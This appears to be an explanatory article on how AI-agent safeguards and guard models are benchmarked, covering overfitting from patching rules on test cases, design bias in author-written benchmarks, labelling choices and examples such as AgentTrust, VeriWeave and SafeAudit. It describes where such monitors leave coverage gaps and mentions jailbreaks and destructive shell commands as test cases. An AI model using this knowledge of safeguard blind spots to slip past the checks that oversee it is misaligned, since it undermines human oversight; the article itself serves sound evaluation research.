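# Safety benchmarks built by the authors of the method they test: overfitting, held-out cases and small categories

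## Safeguards, benchmarks and held-out cases

A safeguard for an AI system checks a request to the system, or an action the system is about to take, and allows, flags or blocks it. Some safeguards are sets of hand-written rules. Others are guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise harmful input, or screening prompts, which are written instructions for a general-purpose language model to judge the request or action. Developers test a safeguard on a benchmark, a fixed collection of cases, each labelled with the right answer. A benchmark is author-constructed when the people who propose the safeguard also wrote the cases, the labels or the scoring.

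Suppose a researcher writes a set of rules against dangerous shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). She writes 100 test commands, notes the right verdict for each, and runs the rules, which get 88 right. She reads the 12 failures, adds or changes a rule for each, runs the test again and reports 100%. Her rules are probably better than before, but the 100% doesn't show by how much. She would get that score even if each new rule matched only one failed command, in which case the rules would still get only about 88% of new commands of the same kind right. If the new rules cover whole families of commands, they may get well over 90%.

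Each of her changes is a patch, a change to the safeguard that responds to a particular failed case. The 88% is the pre-patch score. After the patches, her test commands are exposed cases, because their text, labels or results have influenced the rules.

### What a safeguard takes in and puts out

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands, send web requests or query a database. A safeguard can sit between the model and the tools and return a verdict on each action before it runs. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes such a safeguard, consisting mainly of 170 rules.

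Suppose an agent is tidying up a software project and proposes `rm -rf ./node_modules`, which deletes a folder of downloaded packages. The safeguard receives a record with the action type, tool name and command text. The right verdict is "allow", since the developer can download the packages again. If the target were `/` instead, the command would try to delete everything on the machine, and the right verdict would be "block". Reading the project's `README.md` gets "allow", while reading `.env`, a file where developers often keep passwords, gets "warn". Yang wrote cases in near-pairs like these so that keyword matching alone cannot earn a high score. For example, a rule that blocks every `rm -rf` would wrongly block the deletion of `node_modules`. A fourth verdict, "review", passes the decision to a person or a second policy.

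Accuracy is the share of all cases where the safeguard's verdict matches the label. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the safeguard flags or blocks. The false-negative rate is the share of cases it should block that it lets through. A "warn" counts as letting a case through, because the action still runs. The table shows these measures for the 300 cases of Yang's first benchmark. The paper gives the rates and the number of cases under each label, and the error counts are calculated from those.

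| Correct label | Cases | What counts as an error | Errors | Resulting figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 133 | any verdict except allow | 3 | false-positive rate 2.3% |
| Warn | 38 | enters neither error rate | – | – |
| Block | 129 | allow or warn | 7 | false-negative rate 5.4% |
| All | 300 | verdict differs from label | 15 | accuracy 95.0% |

The two error rates account for ten of the fifteen mistakes. The other five must be "warn" cases that received some other verdict, or dangerous actions that went to review when the label was "block". (These 300 cases also guided the writing of the rules, so the table illustrates the definitions and should not be read as a forecast.)

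Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a safeguard that makes the agent useless from one that offers no protection. On this benchmark, blocking every action would score 43.0% and allowing every action would score 44.3%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If 990 of every 1,000 proposed actions were harmless and 10 were dangerous, the rates in the table would mean about 45 needless interruptions and roughly one missed attack in every 2,000 actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed attack does.

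### Training, development and held-out sets

Machine-learning developers guard against the researcher's problem by dividing their data. They build the system on a training set, then compare versions and adjust settings on a development set, which many textbooks call a validation set. They use a held-out set, or test set, only to estimate performance on new cases. The same division applies to hand-written rules, because an author who reads example attacks and writes rules for them is fitting the rules to those examples, much as a training algorithm fits a model to its data.

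A held-out score is valid when the system under test is independent of the held-out data, as *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains. Keeping the cases in a separate file is not enough. Let p be the share of all new cases that a safeguard would get right. If its author freezes the safeguard first and then draws the held-out cases at random from those new cases, it gets each one right with probability p. The expected score is then exactly p, however the author arrived at the rules, and the actual score differs from p only because of random sampling.

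This argument fails after patching. Once the author has fixed a failed case, that case is certain to pass, whatever p is. If the author fixes every failure, a good safeguard and a mediocre one will both score 100%.

Learning only the score on held-out cases can be enough to void the guarantee. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) gives the example of machine-learning competitions, where entrants never see the held-out cases. An entrant who changes a model because of an earlier score has still made the model depend on those cases. Hardt adds that the same thing can happen to a benchmark that a company uses internally to test improvements before deployment, which is how many safeguards are developed. A developer who reads the failed commands learns much more about the cases than a score would reveal.

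Testing repeatedly on the same cases, when each new version depends on earlier results, is usually called adaptive reuse. Testing many versions and reporting the best one also inflates the score, but if the full list of versions is fixed before the test, a standard statistical correction can account for the number of tries, as Dwork and colleagues point out. Under adaptive reuse, the list can't be fixed in advance because each version is a response to how the previous one did.

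The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over, and *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set can never again be a true one, in the strictest sense, after information from it has reached the modeller. A reused test set can still give an accurate score, but the guarantee is lost. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) stresses that reuse remains a problem even when the test set stays hidden, but observes that the empirical evidence is often more reassuring than the theory. Studies of image recognition and of public prediction competitions found little severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. These findings may not carry over to a rule set whose author repairs individual failures by hand, since a rule can be as narrow as a single command.

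### Three ways for a score to mislead

So far the comparison has been between the cases in a benchmark and fresh cases of the same kind. A deployer cares about something further away, namely the actions that real agents will propose. The distance between a reported score and accuracy in real use therefore has two parts:

score − accuracy in use = (score − accuracy on fresh cases of the same design) + (accuracy on fresh cases of the same design − accuracy in use)

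The first bracket contains two errors. *Chance from few cases* arises because a small set may happen to contain easy or hard cases. *Overfitting to cases* means gains on the tested cases that do not carry over to new cases of the same kind. The second bracket is *design bias*, an advantage the safeguard gets from how its authors designed the benchmark. Testing on new cases of the same design does not remove it.

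The division adapts one from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). They built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing models lost 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divided these losses into three parts: random sampling error, an "adaptivity gap" from tuning on the old test set, and a "distribution gap" between the old images and the new ones.

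The new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, so the 95% margin of error was at most about one point either way, too small to matter. Safeguard benchmarks rarely have margins that small. Yang's first benchmark has 50 cases in each of its six risk categories, so a single case moves a category's score by two points, and a confidence interval (a range that expresses the uncertainty due to chance) would be wide. Adding more independently drawn cases reduces this uncertainty.

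Enlarging a benchmark does not by itself reduce overfitting to its cases if the author keeps patching whatever fails. For example, if an agent tries to delete the system file `/etc/hosts` in a test case, a rule that names `/etc/hosts` fixes that case but does not protect `/etc/passwd`, which is in the same folder and matters at least as much. Authors can reduce this error by freezing the safeguard and scoring it on cases that have not influenced it.

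Design bias is harder to see from inside a project. An author who thinks danger is visible in the text of a command will write rules that check the text, and will also tend to write test cases that those rules can catch. If she then writes a thousand new cases without changing the rules, chance and overfitting will add almost no error to the new score, but the new cases will share the old assumption. They may never include an action that is harmful only because of what the agent did earlier. Cases and labels from people who did not help build the safeguard reduce this bias, and the cases should ideally come from the actions of real agents.

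The analogy with the image study is imperfect here. Nobody had designed either of its two test sets around a particular model, so there was no reason for the distribution gap between them to favour one model over another. When the same person writes the rules and the test, the gap is likely to favour the safeguard.

The errors are also hard to tell apart afterwards. Recht and colleagues state that they could not separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model and needed models from a decade of research to do so. If overfitting had caused the losses, later models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning on the same images. They lost less, so Recht and colleagues attributed the losses to the distribution gap. A paper with one safeguard and one final score has no such history. If the safeguard later does worse on somebody else's cases, readers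 cannot tell from the drop alone whether narrow patches or a favorable design caused it.

### Why authors write their own benchmarks

Writing the test for one's own safeguard is not misconduct, and developers often have little choice. Agents create risks that older chatbot tests never covered. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that nobody can filter a file deletion or a bank transfer that has already happened. The first team to build a safeguard for a new kind of action will usually find that no one has collected labelled examples of it.

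Dozens of outside tests for agents now exist. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports a systematic search that yielded 80 benchmarks of the security or safety of tool-using agents. Li and colleagues, using narrower criteria, catalogue 40, of which only two date from 2023. This weakens the excuse that nothing is available but does not eliminate it, because an available benchmark may measure the wrong thing.

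Many of these benchmarks test the agent by recording whether it carried out a harmful task or followed a malicious instruction on a web page. Testing a safeguard that issues verdicts before execution requires individual proposed actions, each labelled with the correct verdict. An author may also want to cover particular dangers. Yang designed the new test cases to cover accidental harm and disguised commands of the kinds seen in records of agents in real use. Some verdicts also depend on policy. Whether an agent may read a customer's record, for example, depends on the rules of the organisation that runs it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* found that benchmarks often omit such requirements, in which case an author who wants to test enforcement has to write the policy as well as the cases.

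Harmless cases are scarce too. In the survey by Li and colleagues, 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a safe system from one that refuses everything. An author who wants to measure false positives needs examples of ordinary, legitimate actions, and the quickest way to get them is to write them.

Safeguards and benchmarks are now commonly published together. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) lists Safiron, a guard model that checks an agent's plans before execution, as a pair with its own Pre-Exec Bench. SafeToolBench, one of the benchmarks in the survey by Li and colleagues, contains 1,200 adversarial instructions and was published with a companion method, SafeInstructTool, which caught 83% of the unsafe cases and beat the alternatives by 15 to 30 points. That margin may be entirely real, but the same team built the test, so the result doesn't establish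 how large the margin would be on cases written by other people.

*ToolSafe* (2026) tests its guard model, TS-Guard, on its own TS-Bench, which evaluates the guard's verdict on each step an agent takes. It also attaches the guard to working agents and runs them on AgentDojo, ASB and AgentHarm, three benchmarks by other teams. These outside tests cannot check individual verdicts in the same detail, but they measure whether the guarded agents resist attacks and still finish their legitimate tasks, on cases the guard's developers did not write.

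## How a benchmark comes to favour its authors' method

Researchers who build a benchmark to test their own safeguard design it with that safeguard in mind. They choose which cases to include, how to label and group them, how to run the competing methods and which number to report first. Each choice can raise the safeguard's score or lower a competitor's, even if the researchers are honest and pick what seems most sensible to them.

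### Cases that nobody thought of

Authors tend to write test cases that their own rules can catch, and the format of the cases can narrow the benchmark further. If each case consists of a single action, for example, the benchmark can't include one in which an agent copies a customer list into a report and later emails the report to the wrong person.

Other people can look for the cases that a benchmark's author failed to imagine. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) built SafeAudit, a procedure for finding cases missing from benchmarks of tool-using agents. A language model receives a description of the agent's tools and lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger, and ways each could go wrong. It then turns these into test cases, varying the user's job and how many decisions the user leaves to the agent. In one case, the agent replies to an invoice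 in the correct email thread but takes the payment link from a different thread, which may be malicious.

Some generated cases will only repeat dangers that the benchmark already covers. To identify them, Chen and colleagues had a language model write a short instruction for each benchmark case that would have prevented the unsafe behaviour. They kept a small set of instructions that together fixed every unsafe case and added them to the agent's prompt. If the agent still acted unsafely on a generated case, they counted that case as not covered by the benchmark.

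An agent with these instructions would pass every case in the benchmark they came from, much like a safeguard whose author has fixed every failure, but it often failed on new cases. Chen and colleagues generated 500 cases for each of 12 environments, such as email or online shopping, taken from three published benchmarks. The share of cases the instructions didn't cover ranged from 5.6% to 78.0%, depending on the environment and the agent's model.

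The paper's headline figure of "more than 20%" obscures much of this variation. For AgentHarm, one of the three benchmarks, none of the twelve results reaches 20%. The uncovered share also depends heavily on the model. In four environments of another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, it was 52% to 70% with GPT-4o-mini but 8% to 13% with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5's stronger safety training and its ability to apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. A safeguard that matches fixed patterns can't generalise in this way, so GPT-5's low figures offer its author little reassurance.

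The percentages are shares of cases that a model wrote to provoke failures, so they don't estimate how often a real agent would do harm. The model that judged the agent's behaviour was 91.5% accurate, which makes the single-digit results hard to interpret. SafeAudit's evaluation was also built by its own authors. Chen and colleagues devised both the search procedure and the measure of success, and adapted a competing procedure, SIRAJ, to their setting. SafeAudit found the largest uncovered share in 31 of 36 comparisons and SIRAJ in the other five. That ranking deserves some caution, but the gaps in the benchmarks don't depend on it. A safeguard's author could run a similar audit before publication, if whoever writes the new cases sees the list of tools but not the rules.

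### An answer key with the safeguard's own logic

Authors must also decide the right answer for each case, such as whether deleting an old log file should get "allow" or "warn". They do this with a rubric, a written guide to labelling, which they tend to base on the same view of danger they used to design the safeguard. If a case is ambiguous, the safeguard's own output can look like the natural answer, especially to someone who has already seen it.

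The influence is strongest when a program generates the cases and a reference policy, which is itself a set of rules, labels them. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) tested a safeguard for company agents this way in *VeriWeave Govern*. VeriWeave checks each proposed action against the company's policies and supporting documents, such as an approved change ticket, and returns "allow", "review" or "deny". A prohibition overrides every other rule. An action goes to a person for review if evidence is missing or doubtful, or if no policy mentions the action.

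The benchmark, GovernBench, contains 60,000 cases in 30 independently generated batches. A program composes the cases from a controlled grammar, a fixed set of patterns for combining actions, circumstances and evidence. VeriWeave reached the same verdict as the reference policy in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action that the policy would have stopped. Of two older approaches, role-based access control, which grants permissions according to a user's job, scored 58.6%, and attribute-based access control, which also considers facts about the user and the resource, scored 49.5%.

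Mohsenzadegan and colleagues themselves say the gap exists because the reference policy encodes the same requirements for evidence and review that VeriWeave enforces, while the older approaches have no equivalent. For example, if an agent tries to release new software and has every document in order, VeriWeave still sends the release to a person, because somebody must accept responsibility for it. Another company might reasonably let it through. If the reference policy also demands review, the benchmark marks that company's safeguard wrong, however well it carries out the company's wishes.

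GovernBench is still useful for testing whether the software follows its specification when documents are forged or rules conflict, but it can't test whether the specification is a good one. Generating more cases won't change this, because every batch has the same answer key. The 95% confidence interval on VeriWeave's accuracy is narrow, from 98.8% to 99.0%, but it covers only variation between batches from the same generator.

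The generator also affects the results that seem to explain why the safeguard works. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed one component at a time and reran the benchmark. Without the rule that sends unknown actions to review, VeriWeave wrongly allowed 12.8% of all cases. That percentage depends on how many unknown actions the generator produces. If it had produced half as many, the rule would have looked about half as important.

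### What two annotators in perfect agreement can show

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with outside labels. They wrote 150 scenarios based on European Union and Austrian law and gave them provisional labels, 50 for each verdict. They recorded the verdicts of VeriWeave and several other systems and then sent the scenarios to two annotators. Neither annotator saw the provisional labels, the systems' verdicts or the other's answers. They agreed on all 150 cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was therefore 1, the maximum. (Two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 41% of cases.)

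The annotators' labels differed from the authors' on 30 cases. The authors had labelled all 30 "review" and both annotators labelled them "allow", so the annotators rejected 60% of the authors' "review" labels. The paper traces all of VeriWeave's errors to these cases. This makes it possible to calculate how VeriWeave and Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose language model in the same test, would have scored on the authors' labels.

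| Labels taken as correct | VeriWeave | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' provisional labels (calculated) | 100% | 77–79% |
| Annotators' labels (reported) | 80.0% | 97.3% |

The winner depends on who labels the cases. Neither system changed between the two rows, and neither wrongly allowed an action, judged by the annotators' labels. VeriWeave's 30 errors were all unnecessary reviews, which take up a person's time but don't let a dangerous action run. An organisation might accept the extra reviews in return for fixed rules it can inspect. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues deserve credit for freezing the verdicts in advance and publishing a result that favoured the competitor.

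The two annotators had relevant knowledge and worked separately from the same material, so their perfect agreement is good evidence that the labels are not one person's whim. It doesn't establish that the labels are correct, because the authors wrote the scenarios and supplied summaries of the legal sources, and an omission there could have misled both annotators equally.

The annotators' agreement also doesn't show that the cases are realistic. Each annotator reported a mean confidence of 4.87 out of 5, which suggests that most of the scenarios were clear-cut. Real requests can involve incomplete facts and undocumented office practices, and would probably divide people more often. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore call for replication with more legal reviewers, other organisations and cases from real deployments. High agreement between annotators is also not evidence that the safeguard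 works. In this test, the safeguard disagreed with both annotators on one case in five.

### Categories, competitors and the leading number

GovernBench has seven families of attack, and the paper lists each one beside the part of VeriWeave that should stop it. For example, a freshness check should catch outdated documents, and a signature check should catch forged ones. This is a sensible way to test whether each part works, but the benchmark may have no category for an attack that no part of VeriWeave is meant to stop.

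Categories also determine how much each kind of case counts. Suppose an author splits the area her rules handle best into three categories and keeps the area they handle worst as one. An average over the four categories then gives the first area three quarters of the weight. She may have drawn the categories this way because she knows the first area in more detail.

Results for competing methods also depend on how somebody configures them. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues translated their policies for OPA and Cedar, two general-purpose engines that apply whatever rules a company gives them. Both engines scored 80.0% on the 150 cases, the same as VeriWeave, and made the same kind of error. The paper acknowledges that this result reflects the translated policies, so it is little evidence of what the engines could do with other rules. The results for role-based access control depend just as much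 on the set-up. It wrongly allowed about half of all cases in GovernBench but none of the 150 legal scenarios. In the legal scenarios, it sent so many cases to review that only 24% of its verdicts were right.

Authors also have to translate a competitor's outputs into the benchmark's labels. A guard model that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" could score at most 67% under exact matching on the authors' labels for the 150 scenarios, because the right answer for a third of the cases is "review". On the annotators' labels, it could score at most 87%. Counting "unsafe" as correct for the review cases would remove this limit but might hide needless blocking. Yang's four verdicts require a similar decision. Neither convention is obviously right, so readers need to know which one the authors used.

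*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes another source of bias, uneven effort. Authors tend to look for a bug when their own method gives a surprisingly bad result, but may simply accept such a result from a competitor's method. The comparison then favours their own method even if every bug they fix is real.

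The leading metric can then decide which method appears to win. On the annotators' labels, five of the six methods in the VeriWeave study tied with no false allows, including role-based access control, which was 24% accurate. Leading with accuracy would instead put Gemma first. The reported rate also depends on the denominator. Attribute-based access control wrongly allowed 14 actions, which the paper reports as 9.3% because it divides by all 150 cases. A false allow was possible only in the 70 cases that called for review or denial, and 14 of 70 is 20%. An author could lower the published rate by adding harmless cases, without changing the safeguard. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* recommends considering several criteria, because a new method is rarely best on all of them.

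### How much these choices can move a result

Computational statisticians have studied this problem for years, mostly with methods for analysing biological data. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, searched seven journals for papers on supervised classification, where a model learns from labelled examples to sort items into known classes, as a guard model does. They found 55 papers from 2010 to 2012 that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and all 43 presented it as at least as good as its competitors. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

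The 43 out of 43 result is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. New methods should usually be better if a field is making progress, and Boulesteix and colleagues included claims of similar performance in the count. Researchers may also drop methods that do worse, or fail to get them published. Separating progress from bias requires the same comparison made by somebody with less at stake.

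Buchka and colleagues collected such comparisons for methods of cleaning up data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. They found 19 pairs of methods that were compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by people who had developed neither. The newer method won 18 of the 19 original comparisons, or 94.7%. In the later papers it won 64.3% of 77 comparisons, with ties counted as half a win.

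If the newer methods were no better than the older ones, they should have won about half the time. The 64.3% therefore suggests real progress, and the 30-point gap suggests that the original papers exaggerated it. General improvement over the years can't explain the gap, because both percentages concern the same pairs. Buchka and colleagues also counted the separate tests within each paper, and the newer methods won 83.2% of them in the original papers and 61.2% in the later ones. The original papers therefore contained some unfavourable results, though their overall rankings seldom reflected them.

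The researchers meant the study as an illustration and did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced a method and expected those papers to be optimistic. The researchers recorded only which method won, and a win might be tiny, so readers can't use the gap to work out how many points to subtract from a safeguard's accuracy. The gap does suggest that a claim to beat existing methods is weaker evidence when it comes from the new method's authors.

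Researchers still have many choices about how to analyse a benchmark after the results are in. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients, tested on 18 data sets. They varied which data sets to include (9 options), which performance measure to use (2), how to fill in results when a method had crashed (4) and how to combine results across data sets (4). The 288 possible combinations are all defensible ways to analyse the same study.

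Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of the 288 rankings, and four others reached second place. The remaining method, a baseline that ignores everything known about the individual patient, still reached third. Ten methods also came last or nearly last at least once. The choice of performance measure and data sets affected the rankings most.

A researcher could benefit without trying all 288 combinations. Nießl and colleagues imagined one who favours a single method and settles the four choices in turn, keeping the option that best suits that method each time. Eight of the methods reached the best rank they could achieve under any combination, and three more came within one place of their best. Most needed no more than two changes from the original analysis. The exercise shows how far a ranking can move, but it doesn't measure what real authors do. Ranks can also exaggerate small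 differences, since a method may climb several places by gaining a fraction of a point.

### Two methods swap tests

A later experiment used study designs that real authors had chosen. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) selected two methods for each of two tasks and reproduced the results in each method's paper. They then ran each method under the study design of the other paper for the same task, including its data, competing methods and measures of success.

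PINSPlus and NEMO sort cancer patients into groups using molecular data. A good grouping separates patients who survive for different lengths of time. SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes that are more active under one condition than another, and their creators tested them mainly on simulated data.

| Method | Under its own authors' design | Under the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | first of 4; groups differed significantly in survival on 25 of 34 data sets | among the three worst on the comparable survival count |
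| NEMO | first or joint first on two of four measures | still first; significant on 16 of 34 data sets |
| SFMEB | first in 13 of 15 settings | last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | good in most settings, with some outright failures | last in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse on the other team's test. When the experimenters also swapped the data, the competing methods and the measures separately, the data had the largest effect for both tasks.

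The result for PINSPlus is the most surprising. The NEMO and PINSPlus papers used the same three types of molecular data from the same public cancer archive, and the PINSPlus test included all ten of NEMO's cancer types. In the PINSPlus paper's version of those ten data sets, the method found significant survival differences in nine. Nießl and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the two papers mainly to how each team prepared the data, for example how it selected variables or handled missing values. Readers of the original papers could easily have taken these steps for technical details.

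Four methods are too few to show how common such reversals are. Nießl and colleagues needed papers with public, working code and stopped searching after finding two for each task, so the work behind these four may have been more careful than most. They found no sign that anyone had rigged a design. All four designs looked well thought out, and most of the papers gave reasons for their choices.

### Do authors simply know their method best?

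Authors can fairly reply to such findings that they know how to configure their own method and outsiders often don't, so a drop in performance when someone else runs it may reflect the outsider's mistakes. Nießl and colleagues take this objection seriously. They were not experts in any of the four methods, and they mostly kept the settings from the original papers. They suspect that the creators of PINSPlus, for example, might have rescaled NEMO's data before running it.

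The experiment only partly supports the reply. The same non-experts ran NEMO, and it still ranked first on the other team's test. They also tried a second value for MBCdeg's main setting, which didn't improve its scores, but they did not search widely.

SFMEB's scores barely changed across the 24 new settings, staying at about 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its rank ranged from last to first because its competitors' scores varied. It clearly won in five settings, where many genes differed between the conditions and most of those genes were more active in the same condition. Most of its creators' own simulations had been of that kind. Better parameter settings for SFMEB might have raised the 0.65, but they can't explain why its rank depended so much on the type of data.

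The reply remains plausible for PINSPlus. But if a method needs its creators to prepare the data, that is important for anyone who plans to use it without them. Nießl and colleagues suggest that how well a method performs for non-experts may matter more than how well it performs for experts.

If authors get the best out of their own method because they know it well, they probably get less out of competing methods they know less well. So even if their expertise justifies the new method's score, it gives readers a reason to distrust the margin over the competitors.

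The risk of misconfiguring a safeguard depends on how much there is to configure. An outsider can run a fixed set of rules exactly as its author does, so misconfiguration is a weak explanation if the rules fail on other people's cases. Outsiders are more likely to misconfigure a guard model with an adjustable threshold, or a screening prompt that works with one language model but not another. Authors can reduce the problem by publishing recommended settings or by running their own safeguard on another team's benchmark.

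A method can look misconfigured when it is tested on a task it wasn't designed for. Rules written for shell commands will do badly on bank transfers, but that failure isn't evidence of bias in the original benchmark. Nießl and colleagues had trouble deciding which tests were fair to which method, because it was unclear from the papers exactly where the methods should apply.

NEMO was the only method that kept its lead. Unusually, its creators tested it with the data, competitors and measures from a comparison study they had published a year earlier, so they had fixed most of the design before they had results for NEMO. A single case proves little, but Nießl and colleagues similarly recommend that authors test a finished method under a design from an earlier study, preferably one by other people.

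## What happens when rules are patched on held-out cases

An author often begins a fair test correctly by freezing her rules, writing new cases and running the rules on them once. Then she reads the failures, adds a rule for each one, runs the same cases again and publishes the second score. She may still call the cases held-out because she wrote them after the freeze, but they became exposed cases when she used them to change the rules.

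### The loop in numbers

Suppose there are 200 new cases and the frozen rules get 170 right, a pre-patch score of 85%. The author patches all 30 failures and the score rises to 100%. Among all the other cases of this kind that the frozen rules would get wrong, let g be the share that her patches also fix. The frozen rules fail on about 15% of new cases, so if the patches break nothing,

accuracy on new cases = 85% + 15% × g

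| g | Accuracy on new cases | Overstatement in the published 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 15 points |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 7.5 points |
| 0.8 | 97% | 3 points |

The author was right to patch the rules, since they improve in every row but the first. If she publishes both scores, readers at least know that the patched rules probably score between 85% and 100%.

Let g be the share of the unpatched rules' failures on fresh cases that the patched rules get right. Retesting the patched rules on the held-out cases that prompted the patches can't measure g. A researcher can estimate it by running both versions on the same fresh cases. If the unpatched rules fail on 30 of them and the patched rules get 6 of those 30 right, g is about 0.2.

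### What makes g large or small

Suppose one failure is a command that deletes a company's main database, called `shop-prod`. A rule that names `shop-prod` fixes only this case. A rule against deleting any database with `prod` in its name covers more cases, but not a database called `live`. A rule that checks whether the company has marked the database as in use by customers would cover both, as long as somebody keeps the marks up to date. Each of the three rules would add one case to the retest score.

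Even a rule that covers every command of its kind does nothing about kinds that never came up in the test. Suppose the 30 failures fall into 16 kinds, 12 of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to estimate how often new kinds will turn up, puts the chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind at about 12 in 30. Then g can't be much above 0.6, or accuracy much above 94%, even if every patch is perfect for its kind. An author can make this calculation from her own list of failures, though she has to decide what counts as a kind.

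In practice, patches vary a lot in how well they carry over to new cases. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that writes rules after an agent causes a harmful incident. In a three-round test, the agent began without rules and carried the rules from each round into the next. Incidents fell sharply, and the set of rules grew in the second round but not in the third. This would happen if a few rules covered most of the risks in one area, but also if the same tasks were repeated. The more the later tasks differ from the earlier ones, the stronger the evidence that the rules carry over.

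*Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences built from a few observed jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Defences made of text patterns did well against further attacks that used the same strategy. Against variants of those attacks, their performance fell much more than that of a guard model retrained on the same examples, although they still did better than no defence. How well a patch appears to generalise therefore depends on the new cases as well as on the patch, and testing on closely related cases can make a narrow patch look general.

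*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) logs 118 failures by coding agents and shows how small g can be in everyday work. The largest group of failures involved outdated documents. Each automatic check the author added caught one form of staleness, and statements that no check covered kept going stale. For 57 of the 118 failures, the author only corrected the affected document or record, which left no rule or check to catch the next failure.

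### When a patch breaks something else

The formula assumes that the patches do no damage. A rule against deleting any database at all would protect both `shop-prod` and `live`, but it would also stop a developer from clearing out a test database. If h is the share of previously correct new cases that the patches now get wrong, the full formula is

accuracy on new cases = 85% + 15% × g − 85% × h

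If the patches repair a fifth of the failures (g = 0.2), they gain 3 points. That gain disappears if they also spoil about 3.5% of the correct verdicts (h = 0.035), because the rules had far more correct verdicts than failures. The retest reveals this damage only if the 200 cases happen to include the harmless actions that the new rules flag.

Some newer systems that write rules automatically try to limit the damage from rule changes. In *VEPA* (2026), a language model that proposes a patch receives examples to repair and examples to keep. It must make the smallest suitable edit, check which examples depend on a rule before changing it, and split rules that are too broad. *AgentGuard* (2026) lets a general rule replace a specific one only if the replacement doesn't restrict any more legitimate behaviour.

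These precautions keep h down, but they can also keep g down, since the smallest edit that repairs a case is often narrow. The examples to keep also become exposed cases, and a safeguard that still passes them may break others. Some side effects are harder to foresee. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* describes a background timer that was added to synchronise files and stop agents from editing outdated copies. The log lists it among the fixes that caused new failures.

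### AgentTrust's first 300 cases

Yang was more open about this loop in AgentTrust than most safeguard developers are. Yang later ran the old versions of the rules on the current 300 cases, so every row of the table uses the same labels. The paper gives the percentages, and the numbers of correct verdicts are calculated from them.

| Version | Rules | Accuracy | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | 22 | 44.3% | 133 |
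| 0.3.0 | 68 | 94.0% | 282 |
| 0.3.1 | 86 | 97.7% | 293 |
| 0.4.0 | 170 | 97.0% | 291 |
| 0.5.0 | 170 | 97.0% | 291 |

Version 0.2.0 scored the same as a safeguard that allows everything, so it was either stopping very little or making about as many mistakes as it prevented. The next 46 rules came with 149 more correct verdicts, about three per rule, which is some evidence that they weren't patches for single cases. But cases from one author tend to resemble each other, so a rule can cover three of them and still be fairly narrow.

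The last 84 rules make up almost half of the total, but the score fell by two cases when Yang added them. They may mostly concern cloud services and other tools that the 300 cases rarely involve. This benchmark would give nearly the same score whether the rules were excellent or useless.

Four more rules exist only for the benchmark. They match made-up web addresses, such as `evil.com`, that some test cases use as the attacker's site. AgentTrust scores 97.0% with these rules and 95.0% without them, a difference of six cases. Their g is practically zero, because real attackers don't use those addresses. Yang keeps them in a separate file, leaves them out of the product and uses 95.0% as the main result. The last two rows of the table include the four rules.

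Yang also published a split of the 300 cases for other researchers to use, with 204 for development and 96 for testing. The paper gives no separate score for the 96. Such a score wouldn't be a held-out result for AgentTrust, because Yang used all 300 cases to guide its development.

### A second set, written after a freeze

Yang recognised that the rules might overfit the first benchmark and wrote 630 more cases after freezing the rules of version 0.4.0. The new cases come in five batches and cover tools that the first set leaves out. The right verdict is "allow" for 188 cases, "warn" for 98 and "block" for 344. When a case revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the set. The published scores, 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another, come from the patched rules.

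Yang discloses the patching in the abstract and explicitly declines to call the result "zero-shot", which would mean that the test cases had no influence on the system. Yang also published the cases, labels and code, and invited others to dispute the labels. Many authors would have reported the same percentage as a held-out result, and readers would have been unable to tell that the rules had been patched.

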